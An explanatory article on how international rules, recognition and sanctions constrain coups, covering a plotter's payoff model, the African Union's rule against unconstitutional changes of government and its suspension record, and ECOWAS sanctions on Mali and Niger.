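# International rules, recognition and sanctions as constraints on coups

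## How foreign reactions enter a coup plotter's calculation

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove the head of government. During the Cold War, coups were a common route to power in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia, and foreign governments usually dealt with whoever held the capital afterwards. Since about 1990, regional organisations, the United Nations and individual governments have tried to deter coups by suspending the country's membership, cutting its aid, freezing its leaders' assets, or refusing to recognise them as a government. Researchers call the expectation behind these measures the anti-coup norm. The measures are based on the assumption that a new government needs things from abroad that other states can withhold, and that plotters take this into account before they act.

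### What counts as a coup

The most widely used academic definition of a coup comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup as any illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. The 1991 coup in Moscow failed by this test because the men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev kept him out of office for only three days. A coup need not involve deaths, and most are bloodless. The definition excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

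A coup attempt has to come from inside the state. A revolution comes from the masses and a civil war from rebels who need no tie to the government, so neither is a coup, though a coup may set off a civil war. The Tanzanian army's overthrow of the Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979 was an invasion. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 was a coup, because Iranians carried it out and the CIA only supported them. The insiders may be civilians, such as Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 coup attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the army.

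The target of a coup must be the person in office. This excludes rigged elections, which keep an incumbent in place, and self-coups (in Spanish, *autogolpes*), in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidates. The word "coup" once meant nearly the opposite. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, a collection of essays on how to define coups, trace it to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used it for the bold and lawless acts by which princes preserve their rule.

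Whether an event is labelled a coup matters because penalties depend on the label. The African Union uses a wider legal category, unconstitutional change of government, which also covers some ways of clinging to office. Mwita Chacha, a contributor to the collection, finds that the organisation has nonetheless paid little attention to leaders who overstay. Overstaying is connected to coups, as in Niger in 2010 and Burundi in 2015, where coups came while presidents were trying to extend their time in power.

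### Instruments and aims

Outsiders have five main instruments against a government, military or civilian, that owes its power to a coup. Suspension excludes the country from an organisation's meetings and decisions without expelling it. Sanctions restrict trade, finance, travel or arms purchases, for the whole country or for named people. An aid cutoff withdraws a donor's own assistance but does not restrict the country's other dealings. Non-recognition means other states refuse to accept the new rulers as entitled to act for the country. Armed intervention uses foreign troops, or the threat of them, to make the plotters leave. The United Nations authorised it in the early 1990s to return Haiti's deposed president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. In *Norm waverers and norm enforcement*, Plunkett and Tansey (2024) treat that case as an exception in the organisation's record.

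Outsiders can use these instruments to deter a coup, by making plotters expect a penalty, or to reverse one, by forcing out people who have already taken power. If reversal fails, they can still try to shape what follows, for instance by pressing for an early election or for a ban on the coup leaders standing in it.

The 2015 coup in Burkina Faso was reversed after foreign powers intervened diplomatically. The African Union suspended the country and imposed travel bans and asset seizures on the coup leaders the day after the coup began, according to *Silent Guns* (2017), an article on Political Violence at Glance, a blog by political scientists. The regional bloc ECOWAS (the Economic Community of West African States) quickly drew up terms of surrender, and the coup collapsed. The effect of foreign pressure is hard to judge because unions, parties, students and citizens of nearly every kind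 had rejected the takeover. The episode is even weaker evidence of deterrence, since the plotters acted despite a continental policy against coups that dated from 1997. Reversing a coup can also conflict with deterring the next one, because lenient terms of surrender help end a coup but make failure less frightening to the next group of officers.

### The payoff model

Economists who study coups often treat the plotter much as they would treat a burglar. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, took their starting point from Gary Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime, in which an offender compares what the act is likely to yield with what he already has. Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, states the rule in the same form. A plotter acts if

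pB + (1 − p)C > U

where p is the chance that the coup succeeds, B is the payoff of success, C is the payoff of failure and U is the value of the status quo. C is a negative number, since a failed plotter may face exile, torture or execution. All of these are values to the plotters themselves, so a coup that ruins the country can still have a high B.

Gassebner and colleagues sort the proposed causes of coups by whether they mainly affect the benefit of a successful coup (B), the cost of a failed one (C) or the probability of success (p). B is larger where control of the state brings control of resources such as minerals, and where a coup could undo policies that have hurt the army, such as budget cuts. It is also larger where the state needs little foreign goodwill because it takes little aid, has no programme with the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, and trades little. C is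 highest under repressive autocracies, which punish plotters hardest. Most of the proposed causes affect p, including weak institutions, a recent coup that showed one could succeed, and officers' ability to coordinate in secret. Neighbouring states also affect p, because democratic governments have reason not to support a new regime next door, and some are legally obliged not to.

Foreign reactions therefore enter at two points. They lower B when they make rule less valuable or shorter. A junta, the group of officers that governs after a coup, has less to share among its supporters once it loses aid, loans and export earnings, and it has less time to enjoy what remains if outsiders force it to hold an early election.

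Foreign reactions lower a coup's chance of success by making people outside the plot hesitate to support it. Plotters need the cooperation, or at least the inaction, of officers and officials who are waiting to see who will win. Gassebner and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem: the plotters have to reassure one another and expect that the population or a large part of the elite will accept the new regime. If colonels outside the plot believe that donors will stop paying and that neighbours may send troops, more of them will keep their units in barracks or side with the government. Foreigners have little influence over the punishment for a failed coup, because the government that the plotters attacked decides it.

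### A worked example

Set the status quo at 0, B at 10 and C at −8, in arbitrary units. With an even chance of success the expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, so the plotter acts. To deter him, foreign penalties must push the payoff of success below its break-even value, the value of B at which pB + (1 − p)C equals 0:

break-even payoff = −(1 − p)C / p

If the coup has a 50 per cent chance of success (p = 0.5), the plotter breaks even when success is worth 8. Success was worth 10 before the foreign penalty, so a penalty of just over 2 is enough to deter the attempt. At p = 0.9 the break-even payoff is about 0.9, so the penalty must remove over 90 per cent of what the plotter hoped to gain.

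| Chance of success | Expected payoff without a penalty | Break-even payoff of success | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.6 | 18.7 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | just over 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | about 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 | about 9.1 |

If B represents ten years in power worth 1 each, a penalty of 2 could mean two fewer years in power or a fifth less value from each year.

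Foreign reactions can also deter a plotter by making his colleagues nervous, which lowers his chance of success. If B stays at 10, he needs a chance above 8/18, or about 0.44. A plotter who starts at 0.5 gives up after a drop of about six percentage points, while one who starts at 0.9 gives up only after a drop of about 46.

So foreign penalties have the most influence when a coup's success is in doubt, as it often has been. In Langer's data, which cover 156 countries from 1972 to 2013, 86 of 183 coups succeeded, or 47 per cent. That rate covers only coups that somebody thought worth attempting, and it does not show the odds that a particular plotter sees beforehand. A commander whose troops no other unit could resist may well be close to the bottom row of the table.

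The deterrent effect of a penalty also depends on how likely plotters think it is. If they see an even chance that outsiders will impose a penalty of 4, its expected weight is 2, which at p = 0.5 leaves them at break-even. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes how states and international organisations often have clear written positions but apply them inconsistently, so coup leaders have to guess what they will face. After the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration put off its decision on aid by avoiding the word "coup".

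### What the model leaves out

The example sets U, the value of the status quo, at 0, which assumes that a plotter can safely abandon the plan. An officer who expects the president to jail him next week may instead value the status quo at −8, the same as a failed coup. He then does best to act however small the chance of success, and the penalty on success would have to exceed 18 to stop him. Sanctions already in force against a sitting ruler can unintentionally lower U by reducing the money he has to keep officers loyal, and Langer finds that Western sanctions are associated with more coups in the countries they target.

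Ideology is harder to fit into this calculation. Some officers want to remove a ruler but have little wish to take his office. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, its leaders barred members of the military from standing in the elections that followed. A threat to a junta's income means little to people who plan to hand over power. Outsiders can rarely identify such officers in advance. As Powell and Thyne point out, coup leaders almost always say they are acting for democracy and freedom.

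Plotters can also misjudge p, their chance of success, because they have to guess it in secret and cannot safely ask around. The Moscow plotters of 1991 evidently guessed wrong. A plotter who puts his chance at 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will ignore a penalty that should have deterred him.

The model also does not show how much foreign reactions matter compared with other factors. Gassebner and colleagues ran over three million regressions on 66 proposed causes of coups, using monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. None of these is a foreign penalty, but the test was severe, and the researchers warn against treating a factor that fails it as irrelevant.

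### The rise and fading of the anti-coup norm

For most of the Cold War, coup plotters had little reason to consider foreign penalties. The United States and the Soviet Union judged a new government largely by its alignment, and sometimes helped install it, as the CIA did in Iran. When their rivalry ended, many regimes lost a patron, and Western governments became freer to attach democratic conditions to their support.

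According to Plunkett and Tansey, the Organization of American States began to adopt measures against coups in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade it had committed itself to suspending any member that experienced one. The Organization of African Unity made a similar promise in the late 1990s. Its successor, the African Union, expanded the rules and regularly enforced them, suspending Mauritania in 2005, Madagascar in 2009, Egypt in 2013 and Mali in 2021.

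Coup leaders changed how they justified their coups in the same period. Hidaka (2019) collected the justifications that officers gave for every successful coup between 1975 and 2014. After the Cold War, officers began to cite democracy, but by the late 2000s that justification had become redundant. Hidaka links these changes to anti-coup sentiment abroad, which rose and then fell.

Oisín Tansey, an international relations scholar at King's College London, came to a similar view of the norm's direction. In *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (2017), he identified two standards that had taken hold since the early 1990s: outsiders should help return ousted leaders to power, and they should ensure that coup leaders stay out of politics afterwards. He argued that, despite real progress in writing such standards into rulebooks and laws, governments and organisations had not fully met them, and the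 norm remained limited.

His later work with Anna Plunkett gives several reasons. Organisations that had promised to suspend a member often sent a mediator or a fact-finding mission instead. The permanent members of the UN Security Council preferred to judge each case separately and resisted any binding rule. Authoritarian governments recognised and financed governments that had taken power in coups. All of this happened after the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, while Russia and China blocked action in the Security Council. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) did not bar the junta's leaders from its summits until October, and it explained the decision largely by the need to protect its own credibility.

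The standard of keeping coup leaders out of politics has been poorly upheld. Political Violence at a Glance's *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral 'Attaboys'* notes that coup leaders or their close associates kept power through elections after the 2013 coup in Egypt and the 2017 coup in Zimbabwe. General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who had deposed President Morsi, won Egypt's presidency in 2014 with little objection from abroad.

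*Silent Guns*, published in September 2017 after two years without a coup in Africa, cited research which found that the African Union had strengthened its norm against coups over time. Zimbabwe had a coup two months later. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, found that Africa had more successful coups in 2021 than in any year since 1999, and more attempts than in any year since 1991.

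Coups could become more common for domestic reasons, even if the norm against them has not weakened. Ernest Harsch, in an article announced in Columbia IAS's *New Publication* (2025), identifies the shortcomings of African democracies as a major factor. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh (2022) attributes the cluster of coups to coincidence among countries that were already prone to them, and expects no return to Cold War levels. But he agrees with Tansey about the norm, which he thinks has eroded and will probably keep weakening.

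## The African Union's rule against unconstitutional changes of government

The African Union's rule against coups comes from four texts that African governments adopted between 2000 and 2007. The texts define the offence slightly differently, which has led to some of the disputes over which governments to suspend.

### The legal category

African heads of state agreed the first text in Lomé, Togo, in July 2000, when the continental body was still the Organization of African Unity (OAU). The OAU's *Lome Declaration* (2000) lists four situations that count as an unconstitutional change of government:

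- a military coup against a democratically elected government;
- an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government;
- the replacement of such a government by armed dissidents or rebels;
- an incumbent's refusal to hand over power to the winning party after free, fair and regular elections.

The heads of state chose to "restrict" the definition to these four cases in the OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, from the same summit, which suggests that the draft before them had listed more.

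The founding treaty of the new African Union, which dates from the same week, has a shorter and broader rule. Article 30 of the Constitutive Act (African Union, 2000) excludes from the Union's activities any government that came to power "through unconstitutional means". The article has no list and no grace period, and it applies whether or not the previous government was elected. But it covers only how a government comes to power, so its wording does not apply to a president who stays in office too long.

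The Peace and Security Council, a body of fifteen member states that meets in Addis Ababa, enforces the rule. Article 7(1)(g) of the African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, adopted in 2002, gives the Council power to impose sanctions whenever an unconstitutional change of government takes place, "as provided for in the Lome Declaration". The Council exercises that power together with the chairperson of the African Union Commission, the organisation's secretariat.

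The fullest definition is in the African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*. Member states adopted the Charter in 2007, and it came into force in 2012, but it binds only the states that have ratified it. Article 23 repeats the four Lomé situations but drops the word "military", so it covers any putsch or coup. It applies to illegal means of "accessing or maintaining power", and it adds a fifth situation, an amendment of the constitution or the laws that is "an infringement on the principles of democratic change of government". The words "inter alia" mean that the list is not exhaustive.

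Article 25 of the Charter sets out the penalties. Under Article 25(4), the perpetrators "shall not be allowed to participate in elections held to restore the democratic order" and may not hold any position of responsibility in their country's political institutions. Other paragraphs allow the Union to try them in its court and to impose punitive economic measures. Member states may not shelter them, and a state that instigates or supports a coup in another country faces sanctions.

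Barring coup leaders from running for election makes a successful coup less rewarding, but it also gives them a reason to delay the election.

### From condemnation to reinstatement

Under the Lomé Declaration, the organisation's chair and its chief official immediately condemn a coup and warn the perpetrators that the organisation will neither tolerate nor recognise it. The perpetrators then have up to six months to restore constitutional order. During that time the organisation suspends the government from its decision-making bodies, while officials gather facts and make contact with the new rulers. If constitutional order has not been restored after six months, the organisation imposes limited sanctions, such as visa denials, fewer contacts between governments, and trade restrictions, while taking care to spare ordinary citizens.

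Under Article 25(1) of the Charter, by contrast, the Council suspends a state with immediate effect once it observes that an unconstitutional change has occurred and that diplomatic initiatives have failed. In practice the Council can act quickly, and it suspended Guinea-Bissau two days after the coup of November 2025, although the condition about diplomacy, read literally, could delay suspension for weeks. The Council tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs two-thirds of the members voting.

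Under the Lomé text, suspension covers only the policy organs, but the Council now usually suspends a country from all activities of the Union, its organs and its institutions. The country remains a member, so it still owes its financial contributions and must respect human rights, and the Union keeps up diplomatic contacts with it. In October 2026, Sudan's foreign minister, Mohi-Eddin Salem, relied on the difference between suspension and loss of membership when he argued for his country's return, according to allAfrica's *AU Commission Chairperson Expected to Visit Sudan to Discuss Membership*. Suspension deprives a junta of its vote, its voice and some standing, but it does not by itself stop trade, freeze bank accounts, end aid or oblige governments outside Africa to do anything. Heavier penalties need a further decision, by the Union or by someone else.

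The rules on reinstatement are much less detailed. Article 26 of the Charter requires the Council to lift sanctions "once the situation that led to the suspension is resolved", but does not define what would resolve it. In January 2026 the Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, treated a new constitution and a presidential election as enough in Guinea, advising that the country had in effect returned to constitutional order (African Union, *AUC Chairperson informed AU Peace and Security Council members*, 2026). The Council lifted the suspension the same day.

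Mamady Doumbouya, who had led Guinea's coup, won the country's election. The Council had already readmitted Gabon after its coup leader won an election. Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation with Member States in Political Transition* (2026), a briefing by a think tank that follows the Council, objects that the Council did not affirm in either case that the bar on candidacy still stood. João Lourenço, the president of Angola and outgoing chair of the Union, raised the problem at the February 2026 summit.

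### The suspension record

The table gives five early suspensions and those that followed coups from 2020 to December 2026.

| Country | Coup or other change | Suspension | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritania | August 2005 | 2005 | 2007 |
| Madagascar | March 2009 | 2009 | 2014 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | December 2010 (incumbent refused to leave) | 2010 | 2011 |
| Egypt | July 2013 | 2013 | 2014 |
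| Burkina Faso | September 2015 | 2015 | 2015, after the coup collapsed |
| Mali | August 2020 | 2020 | 2020, after a few weeks |
| Mali | May 2021 | June 2021 | none |
| Guinea | September 2021 | 2021 | January 2026 |
| Sudan | October 2021 | October 2021 | none |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022 | 2022 | none |
| Niger | July 2023 | 2023 | none |
| Gabon | August 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | October 2025 | none |
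| Guinea-Bissau | 26 November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | none |

Six states were suspended from the African Union in February 2026, and none appears to have been readmitted since. Burkina Faso had a second coup in September 2022, while it was already suspended. No coup appears to have succeeded in Africa between the one in Guinea-Bissau and the start of December 2026.

The suspensions since 2021 have lasted a long time. Mali has been suspended for more than five years and has no election in sight. According to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026), Mali's rulers banned political parties in 2025 and gave the leadership a renewable five-year term without a vote. These steps suggest that they are in no hurry to regain the country's seat.

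### Hard cases

In November 2017 the Zimbabwean army confined President Robert Mugabe to his home, denied on state television that it was carrying out a coup, and kept up the pressure until he resigned about a week later. The African Union did not suspend Zimbabwe. Mugabe's resignation made the transfer constitutional in form, although he wrote it while soldiers controlled the capital. If the Union accepts such resignations, plotters can get around the rule by making the president resign before they take his place.

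The Union took the opposite view of Madagascar in October 2025. After weeks of youth-led protests, an elite army unit sided with the demonstrators and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The High Constitutional Court ruled that the presidency was vacant and handed power to Colonel Michael Randrianirina, who was then sworn in. Saeed and Weldemariam note in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* that the Council condemned the takeover and suspended the country despite the court's ruling, while the Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc to which Madagascar belongs, declined to do so. Plotters who expect such a split will take the threat of suspension less seriously.

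Chad's case shows a gap in the list of offences. President Idriss Déby died on the battlefield in April 2021 and a military council took over. The Union did not suspend Chad, and TRT World reported the following February that critics were citing the case as evidence of inconsistency. A defender of the decision could say that nobody had overthrown an elected government, so none of the situations in Article 23 clearly applied. The decision is harder to defend under Article 30, which concerns how the new government came to power, because a council of generals that appoints itself after a president's death has not come to power by constitutional means. The general who led the council later won an election and kept the presidency.

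Mali is the main example of a premature return. The Union suspended it after the August 2020 coup and, as TRT World reported, reinstated it a few weeks later, once the heads of a civilian-led transitional government had been named. The Council accepted these appointments as the restoration of constitutional order, although there had been no election and the coup leader, Colonel Assimi Goïta, was vice-president and still controlled the troops. In May 2021 he arrested the interim president and prime minister and took the presidency, and the Union suspended Mali again.

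This second suspension also went beyond Article 23's literal definition, which covers coups against a "democratically elected" government. Mali's interim leaders had not been elected, and neither had Sudan's transitional government, which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan dissolved in October 2021. In both cases the Council acted in the spirit of Article 30, which applies regardless of how the previous government came to power.

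It is unclear who was behind the coup in Guinea-Bissau. Soldiers took power on 26 November 2025, the day before the electoral commission was due to announce provisional results. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main challenger, Fernando Dias da Costa, had both claimed victory. Embaló announced his own overthrow, and according to PressAfrik's *Guinée-Bissau*, the opposition and outside observers suspected him of arranging it to escape defeat, which he has always denied. His role became less clear when the junta removed many of his allies from their posts while he was in exile in Morocco, as reported in Africanews' *Guinée-Bissau : un officier proche de l'ex-président Embalo limogé* (2026).

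The African Union Peace and Security Council did not need to settle the matter. Its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1315 (2025)* treats the event as a military seizure of power and suspends the country under Article 7 of the Protocol and Article 25(1) of the Charter. The Council tells the soldiers to let the commission finish the count and install the winner, and threatens targeted sanctions if they keep interfering in politics. The case would have been harder if Embaló had simply refused to leave, because the ban on refusing to hand over power assumes a known winner.

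The junta did the opposite of what the Council asked. It scheduled new elections for 6 December 2026 and issued a transitional charter that barred its leader, General Horta N'Tam, from standing, as Article 25(4) requires. Ten days before the vote, it postponed the elections to 26 November 2028, citing a lack of technical, material and financial means, so the ban on N'Tam standing has not yet been tested. On 30 November, Youssouf expressed "deep concern" and urged the authorities to reconsider (allAfrica, *Report des élections*, 2026).

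Saeed and Weldemariam argue from cases like these that the rule assumes there was a working constitutional order to restore, when often there was none. They see no stable standard behind the Union's decisions to suspend Guinea-Bissau at once and to readmit Guinea under the man who led its coup. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Union suspended both countries after their coups, and they are comparing a decision made two days after a coup with one made more than four years after. The decision to readmit Guinea does conflict with Article 25(4), and the Union could resolve that conflict by applying the article.

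### Does the rule protect incumbents?

Critics also argue that the rule shields sitting rulers. The Union can suspend a country within days of a military coup, but it usually does not do so when a president removes his own term limit. *Repositioning the AU PSC*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, says that the worst unconstitutional changes go unacknowledged because elected authoritarians bring them about by manipulating courts, elections and constitutions. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé used a referendum in 2020 to reset his term limits, which set off widespread unrest, but the Union suspended the country only after soldiers overthrew him the next year.

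Defenders of the rule can answer that Article 23 has covered maintaining power as well as taking it since the Charter came into force. It expressly includes amendments that infringe the principles of democratic change of government. The Union also suspended Côte d'Ivoire in December 2010, when the incumbent president, Laurent Gbagbo, refused to leave office after losing an election.

The defenders are right about the Charter's text, but no suspension in the table followed a constitutional amendment. The drafting helps to explain why. The Charter does not say which amendments infringe democratic change. Article 10 requires governments to base constitutional revisions on national consensus, "obtained if need be, through referendum", so a president who has won a referendum can claim to have complied. The Charter is even harder to apply to rigged elections, because its ban on refusing to give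 up office applies after a free and fair vote, and a government that falsifies the count will declare itself the winner.

Many of the governments on the Council would not welcome close scrutiny of their own elections. The Protocol lists respect for constitutional governance among the criteria for membership, yet in February 2026 the Union elected Gabon, whose president had led the country's coup. Saeed and Weldemariam argue that once a lawful procedure can count as an unconstitutional change, the Council has to judge the quality of a country's democracy, which is far more contentious than establishing that soldiers have seized power.

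The protection now extends to rulers who themselves took power by force. When soldiers mutinied in Niger in August 2026, Youssouf condemned any attempt to seize power by force (New Vision, *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger*, 2026). The mutineers failed to unseat General Abdourahamane Tiani, who took power in the 2023 coup for which Niger is still suspended.

### Informal consultations and the sanctions sub-committee

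Suspension makes it harder for the Union to talk to the people it wants to influence. Suspended governments complained that the Council excluded them from its formal sessions on their countries, so in April 2023 it began to hold informal consultations with them. Article 8(11) of the Protocol permits such meetings, and Article 25(3) of the Charter requires the Union to keep up diplomatic contacts. The consultations are mostly between ambassadors in Addis Ababa. Each government describes the progress of its transition and the obstacles, and Council members ask questions. The Council usually publishes no outcome.

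The Institute for Security Studies' *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* counts eighteen rounds of consultations up to 27 February 2026. Amani Africa's *Informal consultation with countries in transition* (2025) called the December 2025 meeting only the fourth, so the two presumably count different things. The Peace and Security Council invited six states in February 2026: Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan. Amani Africa complains that putting them all in one meeting leaves little time for each country. Some governments do not always attend, and the Council cancelled a session planned for November 2025 because several had not confirmed.

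Diplomats told the Institute for Security Studies that the meetings allow franker discussion than field visits or special envoys, and that the Council now knows more about each transition. But the institute reports that the juntas have not changed their behaviour as hoped. Mali and Burkina Faso postponed elections that they had agreed with the Union, and the Sahel governments want to discuss security rather than a return to constitutional order. The institute attributes this to the lack of coercion behind the talks.

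The Lomé Declaration provided for a five-member sanctions sub-committee. The Council decided in March 2009 to set up its own, but in 2026 the institute still described it as newly established. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), when the Council kept Sudan's suspension in place in February 2026, it gave the sub-committee the task of helping to identify those giving military, financial or political support to the warring sides.

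The sub-committee held its second meeting on 15 July 2026, on ways to prevent unconstitutional changes of government. The African Union Peace and Security Council considered the results on 27 July. Its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1356.2 (2026)* praises the sub-committee's recommendations for strengthening the sanctions regime without listing them, and urges member governments to respond to their people's grievances. It asks the sub-committee to keep monitoring the suspended states and to advise on how to complete their transitions, but imposes no new sanctions.

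## ECOWAS sanctions on the Sahel juntas

In West Africa, the regional bloc ECOWAS imposes heavier penalties than the African Union, whose suspensions don't affect a country's trade or bank accounts. ECOWAS had fifteen members until Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left in January 2025. Its heads of state can close borders, ban trade, freeze a government's money and send troops. They took the first three measures against Mali in 2022 and Niger in 2023, and they also threatened Niger with force.

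ECOWAS can put economic pressure on the three Sahel countries because they are landlocked and import much of what they use through the ports of its coastal members. They also share a currency and a central bank with five of their neighbours.

### How a freeze works in a shared currency

Eight ECOWAS countries, including the three in the Sahel, formed the West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU, or UEMOA in French). They use the CFA franc, which a joint central bank, the BCEAO, issues from Dakar in Senegal. Each government keeps its main treasury account at the BCEAO and borrows by selling bonds and bills to banks across the union. A freeze then works in steps:

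1. The heads of state order it, and the central bank stops making payments from the government's account. Mali lost access to its treasury account in this way in January 2022, according to the IMF's *Mali 2023 Article IV Consultation* (2023).
2. The government misses debt payments, even if it has the money. Mali failed to pay 2.7 billion CFA francs (about $4.7 million) of interest due on 28 January 2022. Its finance ministry told Diallo and Shirbon, reporting for Reuters, that the treasury held enough but the central bank had not made the payment.
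3. The government cannot sell new bonds to replace the ones that fall due, so the missed payments grow. Mali's reached $93 million by mid-February, as Felix (2022) reported, and $180 million by 1 March, according to Political Economist's *Mali debt defaults due to sanctions reach $180 million* (2022).
4. Suppliers go unpaid too. Mali still owed some of them money in 2023, well after it had begun repaying its bondholders.
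5. The government lives on the taxes it can still collect, and chooses what to spend them on.

When the monetary union blocked Mali's treasury account, Mali had no central bank of its own that it could order to keep paying bills at home. A government with its own currency could have done that, and foreigners could have frozen only the reserves it held abroad. But membership of the union also reduced the harm to Mali. Investors pulled back from Malian debt in 2022, and IMF staff assume that the union's pooled foreign reserves covered the resulting gap in the country's external accounts. Those reserves therefore probably helped to pay for Mali's imports.

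The freeze also hurts people who had no part in the dispute. Banks elsewhere in the union held the bonds on which Mali defaulted. All CFA franc payments from the United Nations staff pension fund, UNJSPF, to retired staff in Mali stopped, and the fund had to find another way to send them.

### Mali, January to July 2022

ECOWAS imposed the 2022 sanctions, some seventeen months after the Malian junta's first coup, because the junta was staying in power too long. Colonel Assimi Goïta's government had agreed in September 2020 to hold a presidential election by 27 February 2022. On 31 December 2021 it proposed December 2026 instead, then offered December 2025 after a visit from the ECOWAS mediator. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2022), issued in Accra on 9 January, calls the new date "totally unacceptable".

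The heads of state closed their land and air borders with Mali, recalled their ambassadors and suspended trade and financial transactions. They froze the assets of the Malian state and its companies in central and commercial banks, and cut the country off from two regional development banks. They exempted food, medicine, fuel and electricity to spare the population. ECOWAS also activated its standby force, a pool of troops that members promise to supply, but only to improve its readiness.

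The junta responded by recalling its own ambassadors and closing its borders. According to Financial Afrik, it argued that the embargo broke the treaties of the monetary union and the central bank. It also sued the union. In March the union's court ordered the union to suspend its sanctions, but they stayed in force until July.

The sanctions had gaps. Guinea, which had its own junta, kept its border with Mali open. Algeria and Mauritania did not belong to ECOWAS, which could only ask them to cooperate. African Business' *ECOWAS slaps sanctions on Mali* (2022) pointed out that closing land borders did little to stop gold, which makes up about 80 per cent of Mali's exports and mostly leaves by air. According to the IMF, new trade routes, food and fuel subsidies and strong gold output probably prevented a sharper slowdown.

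ECOWAS lifted its economic sanctions on Mali on 3 July 2022, after the junta passed a new electoral law and accepted a 24-month transition counted from 29 March 2022. The new timetable brought the promised election forward by 21 months, from December 2025 to March 2024. Mali remained suspended from ECOWAS's decision-making bodies, and the sanctions on individuals stayed in place. In the communiqué quoted in TheCable's *ECOWAS lifts economic sanctions on Mali*, ECOWAS also repeated that no member of the transitional authorities could stand in the election.

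In January 2022 ECOWAS said it would ease the sanctions gradually, once Mali had agreed an acceptable election calendar and made satisfactory progress in carrying it out. That July it lifted all the economic sanctions at once, in return for the calendar and the electoral law. In September 2023 the junta postponed the election, and it has not held it since. ECOWAS therefore used the sanctions to obtain a promise of elections, but gave up its main means of enforcing that promise when it lifted them.

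Soldiers later removed three of the presidents who attended the Accra summit: Roch Marc Christian Kaboré of Burkina Faso about two weeks afterwards, Mohamed Bazoum of Niger in July 2023 and Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau in 2025. ECOWAS had just imposed its harshest measures on a neighbour of Burkina Faso, but this did not deter the Burkinabè officers. They may have concluded that ECOWAS punished juntas more for refusing to set an early election date than for taking power.

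### Niger, July 2023 to February 2024

ECOWAS acted faster and went further against Niger. The presidential guard detained President Bazoum on 26 July 2023, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took power. Four days later the heads of state met in Abuja and gave the junta one week to reinstate Bazoum. They said that if it refused, they would take all necessary measures, which "may include the use of force".

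ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2023) sets out the sanctions, which took effect immediately. They repeated the measures used against Mali and added a ban on commercial flights and a halt to services such as electricity. The text lists no exemption for food or medicine. It also places travel bans and asset freezes on the officers, their families and any civilian who joins their government. One clause rejects in advance any resignation that Bazoum might appear to sign, which rules out the method Zimbabwe's army used to remove Robert Mugabe in 2017.

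ECOWAS did not invade when its one-week ultimatum expired. At a second summit on 10 August, ECOWAS (2023) said that the junta had "defiantly repelled" its diplomacy. On 17 August it announced that most members were ready to intervene. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) lists four that would not send troops: Cabo Verde and the three members already under military rule, Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea. Mali and Burkina Faso had also warned that they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. Nigeria, which would have had to supply much of the force, faced opposition to the plan in its senate.

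The economic measures hurt more. Nigeria cut off its electricity exports to Niger, which had met 70 per cent of the country's supply, according to DW's *Niger*. Niger normally imports most of its food from or through Nigeria and Benin, and both borders closed. By February 2024 Niger had missed payments of 313 billion CFA francs ($515 million) on regional debt, according to AFP's *Niger debt suffers multiple defaults after coup* (2024). Norvan Reports' *Niger misses $24.2 million debt payments as sanctions bite* cites a higher total of $604 million from an official of the debt agency. The share of bank loans in default rose to 22.6 per cent by the end of 2023.

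| | Mali | Niger |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions in force | 9 January to 3 July 2022 | 30 July 2023 to 24 February 2024 |
| Reason | Delayed election | Coup |
| Economic growth | 3.7% in 2022, after 3.1% in 2021 | 2.4% in 2023, against 7% projected |
| Inflation | Peak of almost 15% in mid-2022 | 7.2% at the end of 2023 |
| Unpaid public debts | About 3% of GDP | About 1.5% of GDP on debt and 0.7% to suppliers, in spring 2024 |
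| What the junta conceded | An earlier election date, later abandoned | Nothing |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the sanctions. The war in Ukraine raised food and fuel prices in Mali during the same months. The IMF's *Niger Fourth and Fifth Reviews Under the Extended Credit Facility Arrangement* (2024) attributes Niger's lost growth mainly to sanctions and political instability together, and partly to a poor farming season. The table also understates the peak of Niger's defaults, because the government had repaid some of the overdue debt before the IMF's count.

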